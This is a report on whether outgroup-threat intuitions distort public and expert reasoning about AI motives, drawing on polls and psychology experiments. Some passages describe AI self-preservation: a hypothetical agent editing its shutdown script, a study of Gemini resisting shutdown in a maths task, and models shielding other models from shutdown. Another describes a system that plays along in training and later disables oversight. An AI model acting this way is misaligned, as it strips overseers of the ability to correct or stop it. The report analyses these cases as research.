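# Whether Outgroup Threat Intuitions Distort Reasoning About AI Motives

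## What counts as hostility, danger and bias

Many people expect powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to turn against humanity. The word "robot" itself first appeared in a play about robots that rebel against their makers. Some researchers who build or study AI also warn of catastrophe, often for reasons that have little to do with rebellion. Others trace the fear to human psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think that people project human drives for dominance onto machines. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), calls the fear a kind of "othering", or treating those who are different with suspicion. If they are right, much of the worry about AI comes from how people think and is weak evidence about AI itself.

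Whether they are right depends on what exactly the worried people believe, and "AI will turn against us" is too loose to test.

### Three claims about AI

The hostile-motive claim, familiar from films, is that powerful AI will want to harm or dominate humans for its own sake. The danger-without-hostility claim is that powerful AI could do great harm while pursuing goals that involve no ill will. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, gives the example of people who build a suburb and wipe out the ant colonies under it. They don't hate ants, but they want houses and have bulldozers to clear the land. The harmless-tool claim is that AI has no desires of its own, so nobody has anything to fear from it beyond what its users choose to do with it.

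Critics of AI fears often go from denying that AI would have hostile motives to asserting that it is a harmless tool. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in an article that an "evil" machine would need emotions no programmer would bother to install. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, let alone fight off human resistance. Torres replied to Shermer that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open needs no feelings to wreck a city. The example shows that harm does not require emotion, but it leaves open how likely any AI is to behave like the bulldozer.

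If people see malice in AI because they see malice in strangers generally, that undermines their grounds for believing that AI has hostile motives. It undermines their grounds for believing that AI could be dangerous without being hostile only if the same suspicion also makes that claim persuasive, which needs separate evidence. A survey that asks only whether AI is "a threat" cannot provide that evidence, because people who fear a vengeful machine and people who fear a badly specified one would both say yes.

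### One act, three motives

Suppose an AI agent is working through a long list of problems on a company's server. Its operators announce they will shut the agent down at five o'clock. At ten to five, the agent edits the shutdown script so it no longer runs, and the operators lose control of the server until the next morning.

The agent may have done this because it hates its operators and wants to defeat them, or because it could not finish the list once it was off. It may also have misread its instructions and taken the shutdown notice for another obstacle the operators wanted it to get around. The edit to the script and the lost night are the same in all three cases.

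Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Defeating its operators is a final goal for the agent that hates them, while staying on is only an instrumental goal for the agent that wants to finish its list. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that designers could build an AI that places no final value on its own survival, and that it would still, in many situations, have reason to keep itself running. This is the standard example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. The hostile-motive claim is therefore a claim about final goals. An AI that seized power over people to finish some task would be dominating them, and might be just as deadly as a hostile AI, but it would not be hostile in this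 sense.

The distinction may not matter to a victim, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict or stop the agent. An agent that only wanted to finish its list has no further reason to resist shutdown if the operators let it finish first. An agent that misread its instruction will comply if they explain it properly. Neither change gives an agent that hates the operators any reason to give in.

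Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) report almost exactly these tests in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a scenario from Palisade Research, which had found models sabotaging their own shutdown. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, Gemini received a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. Under the original instructions, it used the command immediately in only 7% of 1,000 episodes, though even pausing to save its answers counted as a failure to comply. When the team instructed Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced. Gemini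 also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers.

A system bent on survival or revenge should not behave like this. The results fit the other two explanations much better, but do not clearly distinguish between them. In a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which looks like misreading. But one commenter on the post objected that a model can recognize that staying on would help with its task and still give more weight to a clear order. On that account, clearer wording outweighs the instrumental reasoning without removing it. The team claimed only that this one artificial setting is too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, if there is one.

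Fortune (2026) reports a possible motive other than hatred, unfinished work or confusion. University of California researchers who saw models protect *other* models from shutdown suggested that the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If so, models that appear to be rebelling could be acting from something close to kindness.

The example is standard because so much depends on being able to turn a system off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the natural reply to warnings about AI is that people could turn off a misbehaving system, and that evidence of resistance to shutdown weakens this reply. That is true whatever the system's motive for resisting. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown during a maths exercise is very different from resisting it when catastrophe is at stake, because a catastrophe would also hinder a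 great many goals.

### What "motive" means for a trained system

Speaking of an AI's motives may itself look like the mistake this report examines. Bostrom warns against it, since people also say that their car "didn't want to start", and nobody should base a theory on that.

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then give it tasks, such as fixing software, score its attempts, and adjust its internal numbers to make whatever produced the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't write the resulting aims by hand, so researchers have to infer them from what the system does.

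A motive, for such a system, is the goal that best predicts what it will do, including in situations it has not met before. The word implies nothing about feelings. It is useful because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, attributing goals to agents helps to explain and predict them. Saying that the car "didn't want to start" is not useful in this way, because "the battery is flat" gives better predictions. But attributing to Gemini the goal of finishing the maths problems correctly predicted that it would accept shutdown once it had finished.

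Attributions of this kind are easy to get wrong. An observer who knows what a person believes and sees what they do can usually work out what they want. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes from this that several attributions may fit the same behavior equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

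Training makes the problem worse because it rewards behaviour regardless of the motive behind it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three systems that would score equally well in training: one that seeks reward for its own sake, one that plays along to gain power later for some unrelated goal, and one with a jumble of narrow habits that happen to score highly. They behave differently after release. The power-seeking system may try to disable oversight, while the system with narrow habits is unlikely to do anything so novel. None of the three is described as wanting to harm people, and the power-seeking system would be dangerous without wanting to.

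### Outgroups and distortion

An outgroup is a set of beings that a person classes as "them" rather than "us" (the ingroup). The division need not be based on anything important. In the minimal-group task, which *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) traces to the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, experimenters sort people into groups with meaningless labels and ask them to divide money or points between two strangers. People often favour the stranger who shares their label, although they know nothing else about either one.

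A distortion is an influence that would push a belief the same way whether or not the belief were true. Someone who watches a film about murderous robots may become more confident that AI will be hostile, but the studio would have made the same film even if AI were going to be gentle. Reading a log of an agent lying to its operators may have the same effect without being a distortion, because an honest agent would have left a different log.

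This is narrower than some philosophical accounts of bias. In his book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is too broad, because a person who makes the same logical error every time departs systematically from a norm but is merely mistaken. The reviewer is more comfortable with the requirement to treat relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways. That requirement is also more useful here, since an experimenter can check whether people meet it.

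On either account, a biased belief can be true. Kelly imagines a world where pit bulls are dangerous and a man believes this without any evidence. His belief is biased but correct. Similarly, someone might conclude that AI is dangerous only because they dislike the unfamiliar, and still be right. An irrational fear of machines could even bring a complacent person closer to the correct estimate of the risk. So if psychologists proved that outgroup suspicion lay behind every warning about AI, they would have shown that the warnings were poor evidence, but people would still have to examine AI systems to find out what those systems will do.

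### What would show distortion

Prejudice researchers have a good way to detect this sort of influence, which is to keep the behaviour the same and change only who does it. In *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (1976), Duncan showed White undergraduates a videotaped conversation that ended in an ambiguous shove. The students, who thought the conversation was happening live in another room, labelled the shove as more violent when a Black man gave it than when a White man did.

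This distortion can come from a stereotype even when the target is not an outgroup member. Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, showed ambiguously aggressive acts to 40 Black and 40 White boys, and both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the figure was Black. For the Black boys that figure belonged to the ingroup, so their ratings must have reflected a stereotype they had picked up. A person could likewise absorb a stereotype of AI from fictional villains without feeling any rivalry between humans and machines.

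Experiments with arbitrary groups can test for group bias without the influence of existing stereotypes. In *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted students by which of two painters they preferred, had one assistant insult their work, and then had another assistant give them feedback. When the feedback was mildly critical, students rated the second assistant's hostility, on a scale from 5 to 35, at an average of 20.2 if the assistant came from the other group and 12.7 if the assistant came from their own. When the feedback was neutral, the ratings were nearly the same (9.3 and 9.1). Only 40 students received the criticism, and the experimenters had made all of them angry beforehand, so the size of the effect may not carry over to calmer people. Still, the pattern suggests that group membership may affect how people interpret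 a report of an AI agent tampering with a shutdown script, which is also unpleasant and open to interpretation.

The method is hard to apply to AI because the cues that mark AI as different are often informative. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with 2,702 people that describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient. But an autonomous system can do more damage before anyone steps in, so some of that extra wariness may be sensible. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI's immoral act lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, and suggested that people see AIs, like other outgroups, as all alike. For some AIs this is accurate, since two copies of a model have the same weights and what one does is good evidence about the other.

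People can also judge a machine harshly without suspecting its motives. César Hidalgo's team ran dozens of experiments that attributed the same mishap to a person or to a machine. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, he reports that people consider both harm and intention when they judge humans, but look almost entirely at harm when they judge machines, and are less forgiving of a machine's accidents.

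People do not automatically treat a machine as part of an outgroup. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) randomly assigned 81 students to mixed teams of people and robots and let them give out unpleasant blasts of noise. The students favoured humans over robots overall, but treated their robot teammates better than their human opponents.

A convincing experiment would give all participants the same record of what an AI agent did and the same account of its abilities and instructions. It would vary only a cue that carries no information about behaviour, such as whether the agent belongs to the team the participant was arbitrarily assigned to. It would ask separately what the agent was trying to do and how much damage it could cause. If participants rated the agent's intent as more hostile when the cue marked it as an outsider, outgroup suspicion would be distorting their ratings.

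## What the public and AI experts believe about AI motives

Outgroup suspicion can explain the belief that AI is hostile only if people hold that belief. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might do terrible harm, but pollsters have rarely asked whether AI would intend that harm.

### Fear of extinction in the 2026 polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may have been picturing a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

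The 33% doesn't measure how many people accept the hostile-motive claim, because it could include people who expect an agent to harm humanity in pursuit of some unrelated goal, for example by crashing a power grid. The 52% could also include people who think that AI will be malicious but that dictators are worse.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, comes closer to measuring beliefs about motive. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Although "to harm people" sounds like a purpose, "on their own" may only mean without orders, and respondents are unlikely to distinguish intending harm from causing it unintentionally.

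Other recent polls are even less specific, since people can hold the views they report without having any opinion about AI's motives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the figure in its title. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years.

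Polls that ask only how "concerned" people are about AI are ambiguous. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The research organisation Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might be reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious it made them. In its own poll of 2,444 adults the same month, it asked about likelihood and worry separately. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, 22% thought so for fifty years, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Public opinion of AI has become more negative since then.

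Many people also express concern when the question doesn't mention AI. In another survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, which people don't believe have hostile motives.

Describing AI as if it had a mind may change how people answer poll questions about it. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and just 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll about three months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have led people to imagine hostile or frightening agents. But Monmouth also offered more answer options and recruited its respondents differently, so the gap is only weak evidence that the description mattered. Experiments that vary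 only the description, covered in a later section, are a better test.

### Who worries

Liberals have recently become more worried about AI than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

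AI systems' motives cannot depend on how Americans vote, and liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI development. The gap between their views must therefore come from what they read, whom they trust or how they weigh what they hear. This doesn't show which side is mistaken, since liberals may have overreacted or conservatives may have ignored good evidence. It also doesn't show that either side regards AI as the rival group. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the fear of AI may be suspicion of the people who make it.

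In June 2023, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults, some of whom had just used a chatbot for at least ten minutes. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The headline dates from March 2026 but describes opinion from almost three years earlier, and it fits poorly with polls from autumn 2023.

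Participants who scored higher on loneliness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) took a more negative view of AI's effect on the world, while agreeable and sociable participants took a more positive one. Neither loneliness nor a cheerful temperament gives anyone information about AI, so both look like sources of distortion. The correlations cannot show whether lonely people are too pessimistic or sociable people too optimistic, and they concern attitudes to AI in general, not beliefs about its motives.

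If people feared AI mainly because it is unfamiliar, those who know it best should fear it least. The evidence is contradictory. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were more comfortable with technology viewed AI more favourably. But in an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A Clearer Thinking survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 found no relation between how much people said they knew about AI and how much they worried about it. None of these surveys assigned people to use AI for months and then measured the change, so people who were already curious or anxious about AI may have sought it out.

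### The reasons people give

People's own explanations might reveal a belief in hostile AI that fixed-choice questions miss. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme.

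Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports reasons for disagreement that have little to do with AI motives. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% said it was not a threat yet, and 8.8% said humans would keep control of it. Only 5%, fewer than twenty people, said AI was not capable of such harm, typically because it lacked sentience or emotions. One of them thought it "unlikely for AI to have a reason to take over" without emotions.

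Like Michael Shermer, that respondent inferred that AI is not dangerous because it has no feelings. The statement mentions no motive, but the respondent took it to be about a machine with a grudge and rejected it for that reason. The hostile-motive claim can therefore make people *less* worried about AI, if they find it silly and think it is the only way AI could be dangerous. Rethink Priorities did not analyse the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky, even though theirs is the fear that needs explaining. Analysing their answers would still have limits, since people often don't know why they believe what they do.

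The Clearer Thinking study listed 16 worries that people express online and asked participants to rate each one. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control (Travis M., *Study Report*). In all three, the wrongdoers are mostly human. The list included superintelligence and handing more and more decisions to AI, but not an AI that wants to hurt people. Either the researchers didn't come across that worry often enough to list it, or they counted it under superintelligence.

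Ratings of every pair of worries were positively correlated, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who feared for artists' livelihoods also tended to fear superintelligence, although the arguments for the two fears have little in common. People would answer this way if they had a general feeling about AI and consulted it for each question. Outgroup suspicion could produce such a feeling. But a belief that AI will be extremely powerful, or a habit of choosing high ratings, could also explain the correlations, and there is no way to tell from this study which explanation is right.

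In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which were most likely to move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced.

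This result does not clearly count against the outgroup explanation. If people instinctively saw AI as an enemy tribe, a warning that it might wipe them out should have roused them. But competition for jobs did rouse them, and that is also a classic source of hostility between groups. The study also measured whether warnings mobilised people, and people can believe a warning without acting on it.

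Larger experiments also found that people worry more about AI's present harms than about a future catastrophe. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, and others covered its present harms, such as discrimination, or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

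A few headlines can make people more afraid of an AI catastrophe. The added fear is a distortion if editors would have printed the same headlines whatever the facts about AI, but not if the headlines reported a real discovery.

### Tools and agents among the experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in AI. About 10% of those invited replied. Only 9.3% of respondents, at most ten people, worked on AI safety, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

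Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think future AIs will have no goals of their own, humans can always turn them off, and others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. They were also more inclined to compare future AIs to a species than to a tool. That comparison is about the closest the survey comes to the idea of an outgroup.

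The clusters come from correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25. The same correlations could appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, so they don't show that the field has split into two camps. The averages suggest that many experts are in the middle. Agreement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

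On the most relevant item, 51% of respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. Yet most had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting AI to preserve itself. According to the results section, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

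Some experts appear to believe in AI self-preservation without knowing the argument for it, instrumental convergence, but it doesn't follow that they believe it on instinct. If 51% agreed and only 37% knew even a little about the argument, then at least 14% agreed while knowing next to nothing about it, assuming that the same people answered both questions.

The second half doesn't follow. Field asked about the name of the argument, and an engineer who has never heard the name can still work out that a system can't finish its job once it has been turned off. Others may have taken the view from colleagues they trust. The item's wording is also a problem, because a "drive" that emerges "spontaneously" sounds like an instinct, whereas instrumental convergence treats self-preservation as a means to other ends. Someone who knows the argument well might reject the item for that reason, while someone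 who has only seen the films might accept it.

Safety researchers knew the concept of instrumental convergence far better than other respondents, but their average agreement with the item was only slightly higher, at 3.71 compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. Respondents familiar with the concept were somewhat more concerned. Among them, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research explains some of the scepticism about AI risk. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Still, the concern does not look like a naive fear that disappears when people read the research.

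Hostile AI barely features when experts rank dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars.

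"Dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%, though the estimates are too uncertain for the exact order to mean much. The estimate for misalignment, where AI pursues goals that nobody intended, was about 17%, falling to 9% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. When the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and the centralisation of power came second.

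Most of the ill will in this ranking is human. Weapons and cyberattacks are by definition harms that people cause using AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple failure, so we can't tell from its high score which of these the experts had in mind. The panel may be more pessimistic than the field as a whole, because its members study AI risks and were judging the risks they specialise in. But their pessimism does not depend on the hostile-motive claim, and none of the 24 categories requires an AI that wants to harm anyone.

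### How common is belief in hostile AI?

California Insider asked its readers about AI's own goals, and 76% agreed that advanced AI will develop objectives that humans did not explicitly specify, while 79% agreed that AI will at some point act in ways that conflict with human interests. These readers chose to answer a news outlet's survey, so their answers don't show what the public believes. Even if the whole country gave the same answers, that would not show that people believe AI is hostile, because objectives can conflict with others' interests without hostility, as the builders' did with the ants' in Torres's example.

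The hostile-motive claim is well known. People bring it up without prompting, often to dismiss it. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. There is much less evidence that people believe the claim. The CBS poll suggests that a majority of Americans may fear something like it, if they took "to harm people" literally. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that more of them worry about what other humans will do with AI.

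Most Americans fear that AI will do great harm, and many AI experts share that fear. How much of it is fear of malice is unknown, because no pollster has asked people who expect a catastrophe whether they think the AI would want it, would not care, or would be following someone's orders.

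## Integrated threat theory and AI as an outgroup

Psychologists who think people react to AI as a rival group often draw on integrated threat theory, which Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan proposed in 2000 to explain prejudice between human groups. According to the theory, people dislike an outgroup because they see it as a threat. Researchers have since adapted its questionnaires to robots and AI-generated video, and found that people see machines as threatening in some of the ways it describes. But the theory explains dislike, and people can dislike or fear something without thinking it means them harm.

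### From group conflict to prejudice

Integrated threat theory begins with the conditions that make people more likely to see another group as a threat. *Integrated Threat Theory (ITT)*, a Wikitheoria entry (calleyfisk, 2014), lists six. In a town where many people from another country have recently settled, existing residents will see more threat if the two groups have a history of conflict, if there is great inequality between them, if their own dealings with the newcomers have gone badly, if they know little about the newcomers, if they identify strongly with their own group, or if they think public policy favours the newcomers.

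These circumstances contribute to four kinds of perceived threat. Realistic threat is perceived danger to the group's safety, resources or power, such as newcomers taking jobs. Symbolic threat is perceived danger to its values, identity or distinctness, such as the town losing its religion. Intergroup anxiety is unease about dealing with members of the other group, because talking to them might be embarrassing or unpleasant. Negative stereotypes are beliefs that the other group has bad traits, such as dishonesty or aggression, which lead people to expect trouble. The more of these threats a resident perceives, the more negative their attitude to the newcomers should be.

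A negative stereotype is the closest of the four to the hostile-motive claim, since "they are aggressive" describes the other group's character. But in 2002 Stephan and Renfro reduced the model to realistic and symbolic threats, and treated stereotypes and anxiety as possible causes of either. *Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* describes a further division of each into threats to the group and threats to the individual. This division is useful for studying attitudes to AI, because an illustrator may expect to lose her own income to image generators without thinking that humanity is in danger.

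The link between threat and dislike is well established for human groups. *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) combined 95 samples and found that all five kinds of threat it analysed were associated with more negative attitudes, though the outgroup's status affected some of the results. In one study that calleyfisk cites, the four original threats accounted for 72% of the variation in American students' attitudes towards Mexican immigrants. That is remarkably high for social psychology, perhaps partly because believing a group has bad traits is hardly different from disliking it. Other results are less consistent. Realistic threat did not predict women's attitudes towards men, or Dutch adolescents' attitudes towards Muslims.

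Threat can also cause dislike. When Stephan and his collaborators gave students information about an immigrant group, the students' attitudes were most negative when the information described both realistic and symbolic threats. But dislike seems to cause perceived threat too. *Intergroup Threats*, a 2016 handbook chapter, lists negative attitudes among both the causes and the effects of perceived threat. So if a survey finds that people who see AI as a threat also dislike it, the perceived threat may have caused the dislike, or people who already disliked AI may have found reasons to call it threatening.

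### Robots that look human and robots that disobey

Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, call machines "agents of replacement" because people design them to do what humans or animals used to do. They think integrated threat theory suits machines because it covers situations where people see another group as trying to replace them. The comparison only partly fits their own example of the Luddites, who smashed machines in the nineteenth century because the machines were replacing them. The factory owners, not the machines, had decided on the replacement.

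*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) reported the first experiment to apply the theory's two main threats to humanlike robots. Participants watched a video of either an android, which looks very like a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine. Some learned that the robot could outperform humans on various physical and mental tasks. Among these participants, those who saw the android perceived more realistic threat and more threat to human identity than those who saw the humanoid, and they were less willing to support robotics research. Among participants who learned nothing about the robot's abilities, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two robots.

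This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people fear machines for being different, because the humanoid was more obviously nonhuman than the android but caused less alarm. Researchers who study human groups suggest that people value what sets their group apart and may resent a close imitation more than an obvious outsider. That is still an outgroup effect, but it is nearly the opposite of the "othering" that Hanson describes. The greater alarm about the android may also have a practical explanation. A robot that passes for a person could work as a receptionist or a carer, where a metal one might put customers off, so people who expected the android to take more jobs were not necessarily mistaken.

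Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied robots' autonomy instead of their appearance. American participants watched videos of robots performing tasks. Some saw robots presented as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and others saw robots presented as able only to follow commands. Those who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general more threatening to jobs and safety (realistic threat) and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and opposed robotics research more. In the statistical analysis, both kinds of threat helped to account for these effects, and realistic threat was often more important.

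The experiment shows that people care about control, but it can't show that outgroup suspicion distorts their judgement. Some extra wariness is sensible, as in the autonomy experiments of Pauketat and colleagues. Generalizing from the robots in the video to all robots is more questionable, though a viewer who believed the video had learned that engineers can now build disobedient robots, which is relevant to robots in general.

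Neither experiment shows whether participants thought the robots had bad intentions. Later researchers adapted the questionnaire that Yogeeswaran and colleagues used, and their version gives a good idea of what the original covers. Its items include the claims that the growing use of AI is causing more job losses for humans, which is a realistic threat, and that advances in AI are threatening human uniqueness, which is an identity threat. A taxi driver who has lost work to self-driving cars could agree strongly with both without thinking that the cars have bad intentions.

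When people describe their fears in their own words, they do mention ill will, but they attribute much of it to humans. Ferrari and colleagues describe an analysis of comments by 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations. Many respondents feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that robots would threaten human relations and human identity. The fear that people would misuse the technology also came out ahead in the Quinnipiac poll.

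### Making friends with a robot

If people fear robots as an outgroup, they should fear them less after friendly contact with one. Such contact is among the best-tested ways to reduce prejudice between human groups. Across 515 studies, people who had more contact with an outgroup tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21.

In *"Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship" as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots and Beyond*, Kanero (2026) and three colleagues at Sabancı University in Istanbul tested a strong form of contact. A student and a humanoid Pepper robot named Doğa took turns asking each other five increasingly personal questions. Of 103 students, 52 had this conversation and 51 answered the questionnaire without meeting the robot. Those who talked to Doğa reported more positive attitudes towards social robots, partly because they trusted them more and felt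 more sympathy and respect for them. In a second experiment with 148 people from the wider community, the conversation again improved attitudes by increasing trust and, in turn, sympathy, even compared with people who had only been in the same room as the robot.

The paper defines trust in an outgroup as a positive expectation about its intentions and behaviour, which is closer to a belief about motives than anything in the threat questionnaires. If a ten-minute chat can make people expect better intentions from robots, those expectations may depend a good deal on familiarity.

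But Doğa had no intentions for the participants to discover. An experimenter operated the robot from another room, using scripted answers. Participants would have come away just as trusting if social robots were dangerous, so by the definition of distortion used here, the conversation distorted their beliefs towards trust. It may have cancelled out an earlier distortion towards fear, or made reasonable people too trusting. The experiment cannot show which happened, and neither can any study that treats warmer feelings towards robots as an improvement without checking what the robots are like.

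The paper also cautions that some outgroups seem more distant than others, and that robots may not belong to the same psychological category as human outgroups. Contact improves attitudes toward both, but this is only weak evidence that they belong to the same category, since a pleasant conversation probably improves people's opinion of most things.

### One basketball shot with two labels

In most robot experiments, the threatening robot also looks or behaves differently from the less threatening one. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing a label. They showed 138 people, nearly all of them Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Two groups saw the same high-quality clip, but one was told that OpenAI's video generator Sora had made it and the other that a professional had filmed it. Two other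 groups saw flawed videos, either an AI clip in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim or a human one that was shaky and pixelated.

The participants then rated their emotions toward the video's creator and how much of a threat AI poses. On seven-point scales, negative emotions averaged 2.65 among people who believed an AI had made the video and 1.88 among those who believed a human had. Identity threat averaged 4.20 and 3.53, respectively. Realistic threat and intergroup anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, and whether the video was good or bad made no reliable difference to any of the measures.

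Mentioning AI made people more worried about human uniqueness, but not detectably more worried about jobs or more nervous about dealing with AI. This fits the idea that generative AI threatens identity by moving into creative work. Or perhaps a nine-second basketball video cannot change opinions people have already formed about employment. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers had removed 37 of 175 participants for misidentifying who had made the video.

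The two kinds of threat may also be harder to separate than the theory implies. Scores for realistic and identity threat correlated at 0.80, so people who agreed with the statements about jobs mostly agreed with the statements about uniqueness too. The general feeling about AI that might explain the Clearer Thinking ratings could also contribute to this correlation.

As the theory predicts, people who saw AI as more threatening had more negative attitudes to it. The correlations with positive attitudes were about −0.5 for each kind of threat and −0.69 for intergroup anxiety. But Gabbiadini and colleagues measured attitudes before anyone saw a video and threat afterwards, so existing dislike could have shaped the threat ratings. The attitude measure also included the statement "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", which nearly guarantees some correlation with a measure of threat.

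The study does show that perceived threat can rise without any suspicion of malice. A video of a ball dropping through a hoop gives viewers no reason to think its maker wishes them ill, and the questionnaire had no question about this.

### Perceived threat without a rival group

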